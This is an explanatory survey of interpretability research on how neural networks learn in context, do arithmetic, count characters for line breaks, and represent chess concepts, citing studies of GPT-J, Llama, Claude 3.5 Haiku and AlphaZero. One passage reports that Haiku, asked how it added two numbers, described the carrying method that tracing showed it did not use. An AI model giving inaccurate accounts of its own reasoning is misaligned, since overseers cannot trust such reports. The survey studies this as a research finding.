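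Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both behaviours and took the top 2 percent for each. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. The scores were still related, since heads in each group typically scored higher on the other behaviour than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

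This relation made earlier ablations misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models got worse at tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In models above one billion parameters, repeating the ablation while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

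On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the result was reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the advantage at the 500th token more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Both measures are called "in-context learning", but they track different abilities. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their measure was a choice and that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt's result mainly undermines the later view that large models rely on induction heads to learn a task from a few examples.

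Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads still help function-vector heads to develop. In the seven models for which they had copies from different points in training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Accuracy on the example tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. To test whether induction heads help, someone would have to suppress them during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

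*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large role for induction heads. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, the task was to predict synthetic token sequences from their earlier parts, which is close to what induction heads do by definition.

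Researchers identify function-vector heads by the effect of their output, which does not show how these heads extract the task from the examples. They have a detailed algorithm for induction heads but no comparable one for function-vector heads, which matter more for learning from examples in larger models.

### A task with many known algorithms

The other line of research used linear regression, a task that people already knew how to solve in several ways. Each prompt contains pairs of x and y that follow a hidden rule, y = w · x, and the network must predict y for a new x. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* introduced this set-up in 2022, with 20 numbers in each x. Each prompt had a new, randomly drawn w, so the network could not memorise the rule and had to infer it from the pairs.

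*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that such a network behaves from the outside like any standard learning algorithm, in that it receives training data and returns predictions. Researchers then asked which algorithm it runs.

One candidate was gradient descent, the method that engineers use to train the networks themselves. It starts with a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With N examples and a step size η, one step for a single-number x is

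new w = w + (η/N) × the sum over examples of (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), so the hidden rule is y = 2x, and the new input is 3. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.25, the sum is 2 + 8 + 2 = 12, so the new w is 0.25 × 12/3 = 1 and the prediction is 3. A second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, closer to the right answer, 6.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

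Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention head can compute the same prediction. Their construction leaves out the softmax, which gives what they call linear attention, and puts each xᵢ and yᵢ together in one token. The query and the keys read only the x part, so the match score between the new input and an example is xᵢ · x_new. The head moves yᵢ from each example in proportion to this score, and a final weight multiplies everything by η/N. The result is

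(η/N) × the sum over examples of yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new).

In the example, this is 0.25/3 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6 + (−2) × (−3)) = 0.25/3 × 36 = 3, the same as one gradient step. Gradient descent adds up the products yᵢxᵢ to get w and then multiplies by the new input, while attention multiplies each xᵢ by the new input before adding up.

The head replaces each example's y with the error that remains after the step, without storing w explicitly. The values 2, 4 and −2 become 1, 2 and −1. A second layer with the same weights then fits these errors, which amounts to a second gradient step.

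Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. Because the underlying algorithms could still differ, they also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights looked like those of the construction, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights did equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained network and gradient descent got worse in the same way. When they applied the layer repeatedly with a smaller step, its loss fell just as it does in gradient descent.

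This is strong evidence about the mechanism because it covers the weights as well as the answers. But one layer of linear attention is limited in what it can compute. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer cannot do better than a single gradient step. A well-trained layer will therefore look like gradient descent because of what its architecture allows, and we can infer little from it about what a less limited network would do.

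### Where the match loosens

With more layers, von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks did better than gradient descent with one step per layer. To describe these networks, they introduced a variant called GD++, which also rescales the inputs at every step to reduce the dominance of directions in which they vary a lot. A network that used the same layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly. For five layers with separate weights, they had to tune two extra numbers per layer. The fit was again very good, but the simple rescaling no longer aligned the weights with the construction. The agreement was worse with softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use.

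Von Oswald and colleagues also tried prompts in which x and y are separate tokens, which is closer to ordinary text. A two-layer network then matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer apparently copied each y to the position of its x, much as a previous-token head copies information from the preceding token. They suggest that induction heads might be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

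The two ideas overlap. An induction head adds up the tokens that followed earlier positions, weighted by how well those positions match the current one. The linear head adds up the y values of earlier examples, weighted by how well their x matches the new input. Researchers can describe this operation as copying answers from similar cases or as a step of gradient descent. For a single layer, the choice of description may not change any prediction.

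Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues studied larger, more ordinary transformers on the same kind of task in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). They proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, a method that fits a line while keeping its weights small. They then trained networks on prompts with 40 pairs and compared the networks' predictions with those of several textbook methods.

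Their main network, with 16 layers, agreed closely with least squares, which picks the w that minimises the total squared error. With fewer than eight examples of eight numbers each, many rules fit the data perfectly, and least squares picks the one with the smallest weights. The network's predictions were consistent with the same choice. When the researchers added noise, the best possible predictions came from ridge regression with a setting that depended on the noise level, and the network's predictions agreed with ridge regression at that setting.

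However, least squares gives the best possible predictions on noiseless data of this kind, so any network that masters the task will match its predictions, whatever algorithm it uses internally. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this and place their comparison at Marr's computational level, the level of the task.

Shallower networks were more revealing because they made errors. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, but the fit was poor in absolute terms. Comparing a network with a list of algorithms always yields a closest match, even if the network does something that isn't on the list.

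Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results. They trained probes, small networks that predict a given quantity from another network's activations. The sum of the products xᵢyᵢ became readable around layer 7 of their network and w around layer 12, the order in which a textbook method would compute them. The probes worked less well on a network that had learned one fixed rule and did not need the examples, which suggests that their success was not due only to their own ability to fit data. But both quantities were easier to read with a nonlinear probe, whereas the constructions store them linearly.

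A quantity that can be read from a model may also play no part in its computation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a different algorithm for deep networks. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use the error's curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, and usually need far fewer steps.

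In the small example, the exact w is the average of the products xᵢyᵢ, which is 4, divided by the average of xᵢ², which is 2. With several numbers in each x, the division becomes the inversion of a matrix. Newton's method finds the inverse by improving a guess. For a single number s, it replaces a guess m for 1/s with

2m − s m².

With s = 2 and a first guess of 0.25, the next three guesses are 0.375, 0.469 and 0.498. Multiplying each by 4 gives an estimate of w, and multiplying that by the new input, 3, gives a prediction.

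| Method | First prediction | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| Newton's method | 3 | 4.5 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

From this starting point, gradient descent also reaches every prediction that Newton's method produces. The first four predictions from Newton's method match those of gradient descent after one, two, four and eight steps, so the first two are identical for both methods. An analyst could not tell from a single prediction which method had produced it. The methods differ in how fast they improve, so an analyst has to follow the prediction from layer to layer.

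Fu and colleagues did this by comparing the predictions after successive layers with those after successive steps of both methods. Each middle layer improved the prediction about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. In the example, three iterations take the prediction from what gradient descent reaches after one step to what it reaches after eight. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to keep up with the layers. The networks also learned from data whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent but not Newton's method.

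These results count against plain gradient descent in deep networks, but they do not establish that the networks use Newton's method. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run Newton's method at about one iteration per layer. The trained networks progressed about three times as fast, so they cannot be following that construction layer by layer. The comparison shows that their predictions improve at a second-order rate, and another procedure with the same rate would fit the results equally well.

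The rival readings are also more similar than their names suggest, because von Oswald and colleagues describe GD++ as gradient descent with a correction for curvature. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) notes that the distinction is similarly blurred even for one layer, where the proven optimum is a preconditioned gradient step, which scales different directions by different amounts. If researchers may add corrections until the fit is good, "gradient descent" becomes a family of methods, and finding that a model matches one of them is less informative.

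### Does any of this happen in language models?

The networks in these experiments were trained only on regression prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi tested the hypothesis on pretrained language models in 2023. They objected that the earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn in context, whereas language models acquire the ability from ordinary text. They also objected that the hand-built weights do not resemble those of real models. In their own experiments, they gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the same examples either in the prompt or as training data for gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, and the order of the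 examples mattered more for one than for the other.

The comparison rules out a simple equivalence between prompting a model and training it. It is weaker evidence against the original hypothesis, in which gradient descent acts on a small model encoded in the activations without changing the language model's own weights. But that hypothesis is much harder to test in a language model, because nobody knows what the small model would be or where to find it.

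No study appears to have settled the matter since. Yin and Steinhardt's results complicate it further, because they tie language models' learning from examples to function-vector heads, which neither the gradient-descent hypothesis nor the Newton's-method hypothesis predicts. In their conclusion, they ask whether there are still other mechanisms.

### What agreement with a textbook can hide

The two lines of research were vulnerable to different mistakes. The induction-head mechanism was well supported in small models, and researchers went wrong mainly in how much of in-context learning they attributed to it. In the regression work, researchers had precise candidate algorithms from the start, but these were built to solve the same problem, so they were bound to give similar answers wherever they worked well.

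A known algorithm is still useful as a hypothesis if we can use it to predict where a network running it would fail. The gradient-descent hypothesis correctly predicted how the one-layer network would break down on larger inputs. It also predicted slow progress on unevenly spread data, but the deep networks did not show this.

For deep networks, a causal intervention would test the internal steps more directly. Akyürek and colleagues' probes could read w from the activations around layer 12, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. If it does, overwriting w with the weights of another rule should make the predictions follow that rule. Analysts would then know that the network computes and uses w, but would still have to find out how it computes w from the examples.

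## How large language models add numbers and count characters

Large language models learn to predict text, some of which contains sums. When a model completes "36+59=", it might use one clean procedure, combine many partial ones, or rely mostly on memory. Researchers who have studied the internals of several models disagree about which. Others have studied how models decide where to end a line of text, a task that gets far less attention.

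The addition method taught at school starts with the last digits and works leftwards. Many models can't begin that way because they read a number such as 226 as a single token. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has a token for every number up to 361, and Meta's Llama3-8B has one for every number up to about 1,000. The studies below cover answers that models give without written working.

### Many narrow rules

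In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama3. They used activation patching to find the components that affect the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit kept 96 percent of the correct answer's logit, on a normalised scale, when the researchers replaced all other activations with their averages. About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce the answer.

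Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even.

Rules like these can together single out an answer that none could alone. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the logits of the 31 results from 150 to 180, which include the correct answer, 158. If another neuron raises the logits of results that end in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 lead, and a third neuron for results from 130 to 160 would put 158 first. Each neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, and the order doesn't matter. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

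To test how many neurons the description fits, the researchers listed the types of rule they had seen and wrote a program to match neurons to them. The program counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped with the rule's by more than 60 percent. For each operation, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one type. The threshold is fairly low, and the researchers acknowledge that they could only list types that people can recognise.

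Ablations gave stronger evidence. Silencing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% to an average of 66% on the problems that the rule covers, and lowered it less on other problems. When the researchers silenced neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons from other rules. The rules therefore predict which neurons matter for which problem.

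More of the rule neurons applied to problems that Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons' combined boost to the correct answer was slightly smaller on the problems it got wrong. In Pythia, whose developers published copies from different points in training, the rules formed gradually, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

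### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by studying how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360, much as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The numbers below 100 also lay roughly in order of size along one direction. They added a wave with a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. Their version has four circles that share one line,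 so it describes each number with nine quantities.

With numbers on circles, a model could add by adding angles, as in the clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, this would give:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
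| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 |

The circle with period 100 nearly gives the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so a small error matters less there. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the line alone would be enough for addition. GPT-J's representations of numbers lie very close to a line, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80 percent of these right.

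The researchers then tested whether the models use the helix. They ran each model on one sum, then on a different sum in which they replaced the activation for the first number. Inserting GPT-J's own activation from the original sum raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Inserting the helix formula's prediction of that activation raised it by up to 7.21, and inserting a general-purpose summary of the activation with the same number of dimensions raised it by up to 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. This is good evidence that addition relies on the helix. The general-purpose summary did better on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5, so GPT-J probably uses more than the helix to represent numbers.

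In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons as combinations of waves and straight lines. Replacing the real inputs with these fits kept about 75 percent of the performance.

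Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the two numbers go in as helices and that the sum comes out as one, but they could not find where the model multiplies sines and cosines, and they write that they don't know exactly how it builds the new helix. The original evidence for the clock algorithm in small networks had a gap at the same step, and it turned out to be consistent with the pizza algorithm too. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum explained less, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses a modified algorithm.

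Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were too low by ten and 27.9 percent were too high by ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final step. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so if the correct answer is 95, then 85 and 105 also score highly. A forgotten carry could also make an answer too low by ten, but those errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

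### Two paths to 95

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a tracing method that replaces a model's MLP layers with features, up to 30 million per model. Researchers can use it without first proposing an algorithm that the model might be using. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024.

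On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku computes a rough size and an exact last digit in parallel:

1. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
2. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, and from there to one for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results together favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

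The rough path can be off by up to four without affecting the answer. If it were off by more than five, the answer would be off by ten. GPT-J's most common mistake is also being off by ten, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause. Haiku doesn't need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the rough path estimates the whole sum.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart. Ameisen and colleagues show why a model of this kind needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose one feature detected every pair of digits that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the contributions from these four digits would total more than twice the threshold. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those pairs would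 exceed the threshold too, although neither adds up to 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the activations of some features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, and left the rough path mostly intact. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would have suggested 92. The interventions changed the last digit without changing the first, as the account predicts. But the account doesn't reliably predict which digit will appear, and the researchers warn against reading much into that.

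A more convincing test came from text without a plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998, as expected under this account. So Haiku also uses the same table entries for sums that the text never states.

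### The method Haiku describes

The researchers also asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to add because that helps it predict the results of sums. It learns to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations of the school method, and nothing in training makes its explanation match the mechanism it uses.

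The reply was partly right, since Haiku does combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5. But asking a model for candidate algorithms can mislead an analyst. Someone who took this reply literally would have searched Haiku for a carrying step. This is only one example, though the same paper reports other cases in which a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal computation.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

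*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on this question into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. But Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were partly describing the same mechanism in different terms. A neuron that activates for results ending in 5 follows a rule about remainders, and its activation is also a wave with a period of 10. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 can look like one crest of a longer wave.

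Ameisen and colleagues likewise say that their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics and complement the helix. The helix describes how a model stores numbers, while the features describe what it does with them. But some important features in Haiku, such as those for numbers that begin with a 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

The accounts differ on how a model gets from two numbers to a property of their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that it uses trigonometric identities, but did not observe this. Nikankin and colleagues found narrow rules, and the Anthropic researchers found table entries. The evidence is best for the table entries, at least in Haiku, because swapping one for another changed the answer as the researchers expected.

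It is harder to say how much of the behaviour each account explains, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Logit of the correct answer that the circuit keeps by itself | 96% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Important neurons that match a type of rule | 91% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Effect of the first number that the helix formula keeps | 86% |
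| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Performance left after replacing neuron inputs with fitted formulas | about 75% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts of all kinds on which tracing gave satisfying insight | about 25% |

The 96 percent figure concerns only where the computation happens, so it would be the same even if the researchers had misunderstood every neuron. The 75 percent figure is lower but comes from a stricter test, because the researchers' description had to replace the neurons' actual inputs. The 25 percent figure concerns how often the tracing method works. Neither Anthropic paper estimates what share of Haiku's addition the two paths explain, and Lindsey and colleagues say their published examples are cases where the method succeeded. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as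 an open problem.

### Months and long sums

*Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, cites evidence that models from different families share wave-like representations of numbers. Other work from 2026 shows that these representations are not enough to identify which procedure a model uses.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months and weekdays in two steps. One might expect a single step on a circle of 12 or 7, because months and weekdays form cycles and small networks do modular addition that way. To find the month six months after August, Llama would first add 8 and 6 in base ten and then convert 14 into February. The first step uses waves with periods suited to base ten, and the study traced it to 28 neurons that are also used for other kinds of addition. The study doesn't assume that other models do the same.

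*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits for the columns that produce it.

One proposal is that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. Measured in hundreds, the tens are worth 1.4 and the units 0.11, for a total of 1.51. The whole part of this total is the carry, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. A small error in estimating 1.51 would not change the carry, but if the true value were 1.98, an estimate of 2.01 would make the first digit too high by one.

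This explains why the model's wrong digits are usually off by one, and it correctly predicts that errors cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues could also read the correct digit from the activations when the model wrote a wrong one, and they used these readings to correct many of its errors. But most of this evidence comes from probes on the final layer, so it shows what information the model has just before it answers, not how earlier layers computed it.

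So Qwen3-4B seems to use something like a carry, while Haiku does not on short sums. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark had both expected that models that read numbers digit by digit might need other methods.

### Where to end a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. A model can't see when a line is full, as a person can, because it receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

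When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters and leaves room for six more. The next word, "fathers", needs eight including the space, so it goes on a new line. To predict that line break, Haiku must infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the number of characters in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. Gurnee and colleagues tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

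A programmer would write down the same steps, but the researchers had to discover how the model carries them out with lists of numbers and attention heads.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space that captured 95 percent of the variation between them. The researchers call this curve a manifold, the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and similar shapes. Ten features cover the curve, each active over one stretch of it. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next to 45 to 65. Haiku represents line widths on a similar curve.

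### Comparing two curves

The curves make the comparison easy for an attention head, which computes match scores by multiplying. If the counts and widths lay along straight lines, the product of a count and a width would grow with both numbers, so it would not peak where they are equal.

Suppose a count of i characters lies at 2i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k characters lies at 2k degrees. The match score is then cos(2k − 2i), which is largest when the line is full. If the attention head rotates the count forward by ten degrees, the score is largest when five characters remain. The head can therefore detect that the end of a line is near, whatever the line's width.

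Haiku does something similar on its more complicated curves. It stores the line width at the previous line break, and certain heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they attend to that line break when only a few characters remain. The extra bends help because neighbouring counts on a single large circle would be too close together to distinguish easily. The small networks in modular addition solved a similar problem by using several frequencies.

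One such head produces nearly the same output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Haiku uses sets of about three, each with a different rotation. The sum of their outputs distinguishes every distance that matters.

The last step, deciding whether the next word fits, is simpler. The number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real activations, it ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 percent of the time.

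Counting the characters was the most complicated part. Five attention heads in the first layer together estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Their estimate accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and including heads from the second layer raises this to 97 percent.

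### How the researchers found the curves

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and activation patching without tracing any features, and made little progress. They hadn't thought of separating the character count from the line width, they didn't expect the width to be stored only at line breaks, and they searched for quantities along straight lines. Searching along straight lines could easily have seemed correct, because a straight-line probe accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in the character count even though the model stores the count on a curve.

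Feature tracing then showed the researchers which quantities to look for. The features were still hard to understand, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths. Several counting features were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that each marked a stretch of one continuous curve. After finding the first head that compares the curves, the team correctly predicted that there had to be others.

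They described their findings with concepts from several fields. In mice, neurons called place cells respond to particular locations, and boundary cells respond to a particular distance from a wall. The features for character count and for remaining characters behave in much the same way. The features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, as number representations in animal brains do. The researchers also used the idea of ringing from signal processing, in which a sharp peak produces weaker echoes on either side. The similarities between Haiku's counts show such echoes, and the researchers proved that they arise when many points on a circle have to fit into a few dimensions. Fourier analysis provided an example of a curve that can be rotated along itself, and Fourier waves describe Haiku's curve almost as well as the best possible description with the same number of dimensions.

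### Tests of the account

The researchers checked the curves by ablation and causal intervention. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The researchers used a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicted a line break with a probability of 79 percent. When they replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, the prediction changed accordingly, even if they changed only the six dimensions. They got a similar result when they altered the number of remaining characters.

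Gurnee and colleagues also used the account to disrupt Haiku's predictions. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break. In listings of changes to source code, the same heads attend to the marker "@@", after which the count may have to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose about aluminum, the heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. They tested 180 pairs of characters, most of which had a moderate effect. The few with a large effect mostly came from code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. An analyst who knew only that Haiku subtracts the count from the width would have had no reason to try "@@".

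The researchers still don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, handles words of more than one token, or allows for uncertainty in its own count.

### Counting in other models

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanism was so clear because breaking lines is natural for language models and Haiku is good at it. Two studies from 2026 looked for similar mechanisms in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) compared Llama3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-410m. They found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks. They also found that automatically generated descriptions of position-tracking features could be wrong, so automatic labeling alone might have missed the mechanism.

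In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested four other quantities in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B: the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table, and the size of numbers. Clean curves appeared only where a model could read the quantity from individual tokens. Where it had to combine information from several positions or work out what the text meant, the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape. Haiku's character count is an exception, because the model has to add it up over a whole line but still stores it on a clean curve. The rotation of one curve against another was also four to ten times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma-2 models.

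## Game-playing networks, including some stronger than any human

In the cases so far, people could do the task at least as well as the network. Games let researchers study networks that outperform people. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades. Some newer ones learned by playing against themselves, so these may have found ideas that human players lack. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces a new network design for chess, calls modern engines "decisively superhuman" and says their behaviour is opaque even to experts.

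Two of these programs, DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, work in much the same way. A neural network estimates from a position who will win and which moves are promising. A search program written by people uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and plays the move it has explored most. Both programs are stronger than any human when they use the search, and Leela's network still plays at about grandmaster level without it.

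A chess player can learn to use a network's concept from examples without anyone explaining how the network's weights compute it. An analyst can also explain a network's computation without players learning anything new from the explanation.

### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* whether its network had still developed the concepts of human chess theory. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The team also wrote 116 functions of their own.

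They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from each layer's activations, using positions from human games. Each probe could use only a small part of a layer's 16,384 activations, which made it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. Halfway through the trained network, a probe accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes detected the opponent's checkmate threats more accurately in later layers, so the network seems to consider at least the opponent's next move.

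This kind of search can find only concepts that someone has already written down as functions, so it misses any idea in AlphaZero that isn't on the list. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Probes could barely read some concepts, many of them about pawns, but the network may store these in a form that a sparse linear probe misses. A high score is ambiguous too, because the network may be representing something that only tends to occur alongside the named concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

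A probe's errors were occasionally informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction was more favourable to White than the score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula ignores such captures because Stockfish handles them in its search, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them. The researchers had not listed this difference in advance, but they could recognise it because every chess player understands what losing a queen means.

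### Finding concepts without naming them

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of concepts. They selected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation the search chose with continuations it had explored and rejected.

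They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that the network represented it as a direction in its activations. They therefore looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that at every step

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line).

For example, if AlphaZero chooses lines that make its pieces more active, v might measure piece activity. Researchers can reverse the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero avoids. They can calculate v without knowing what it means.

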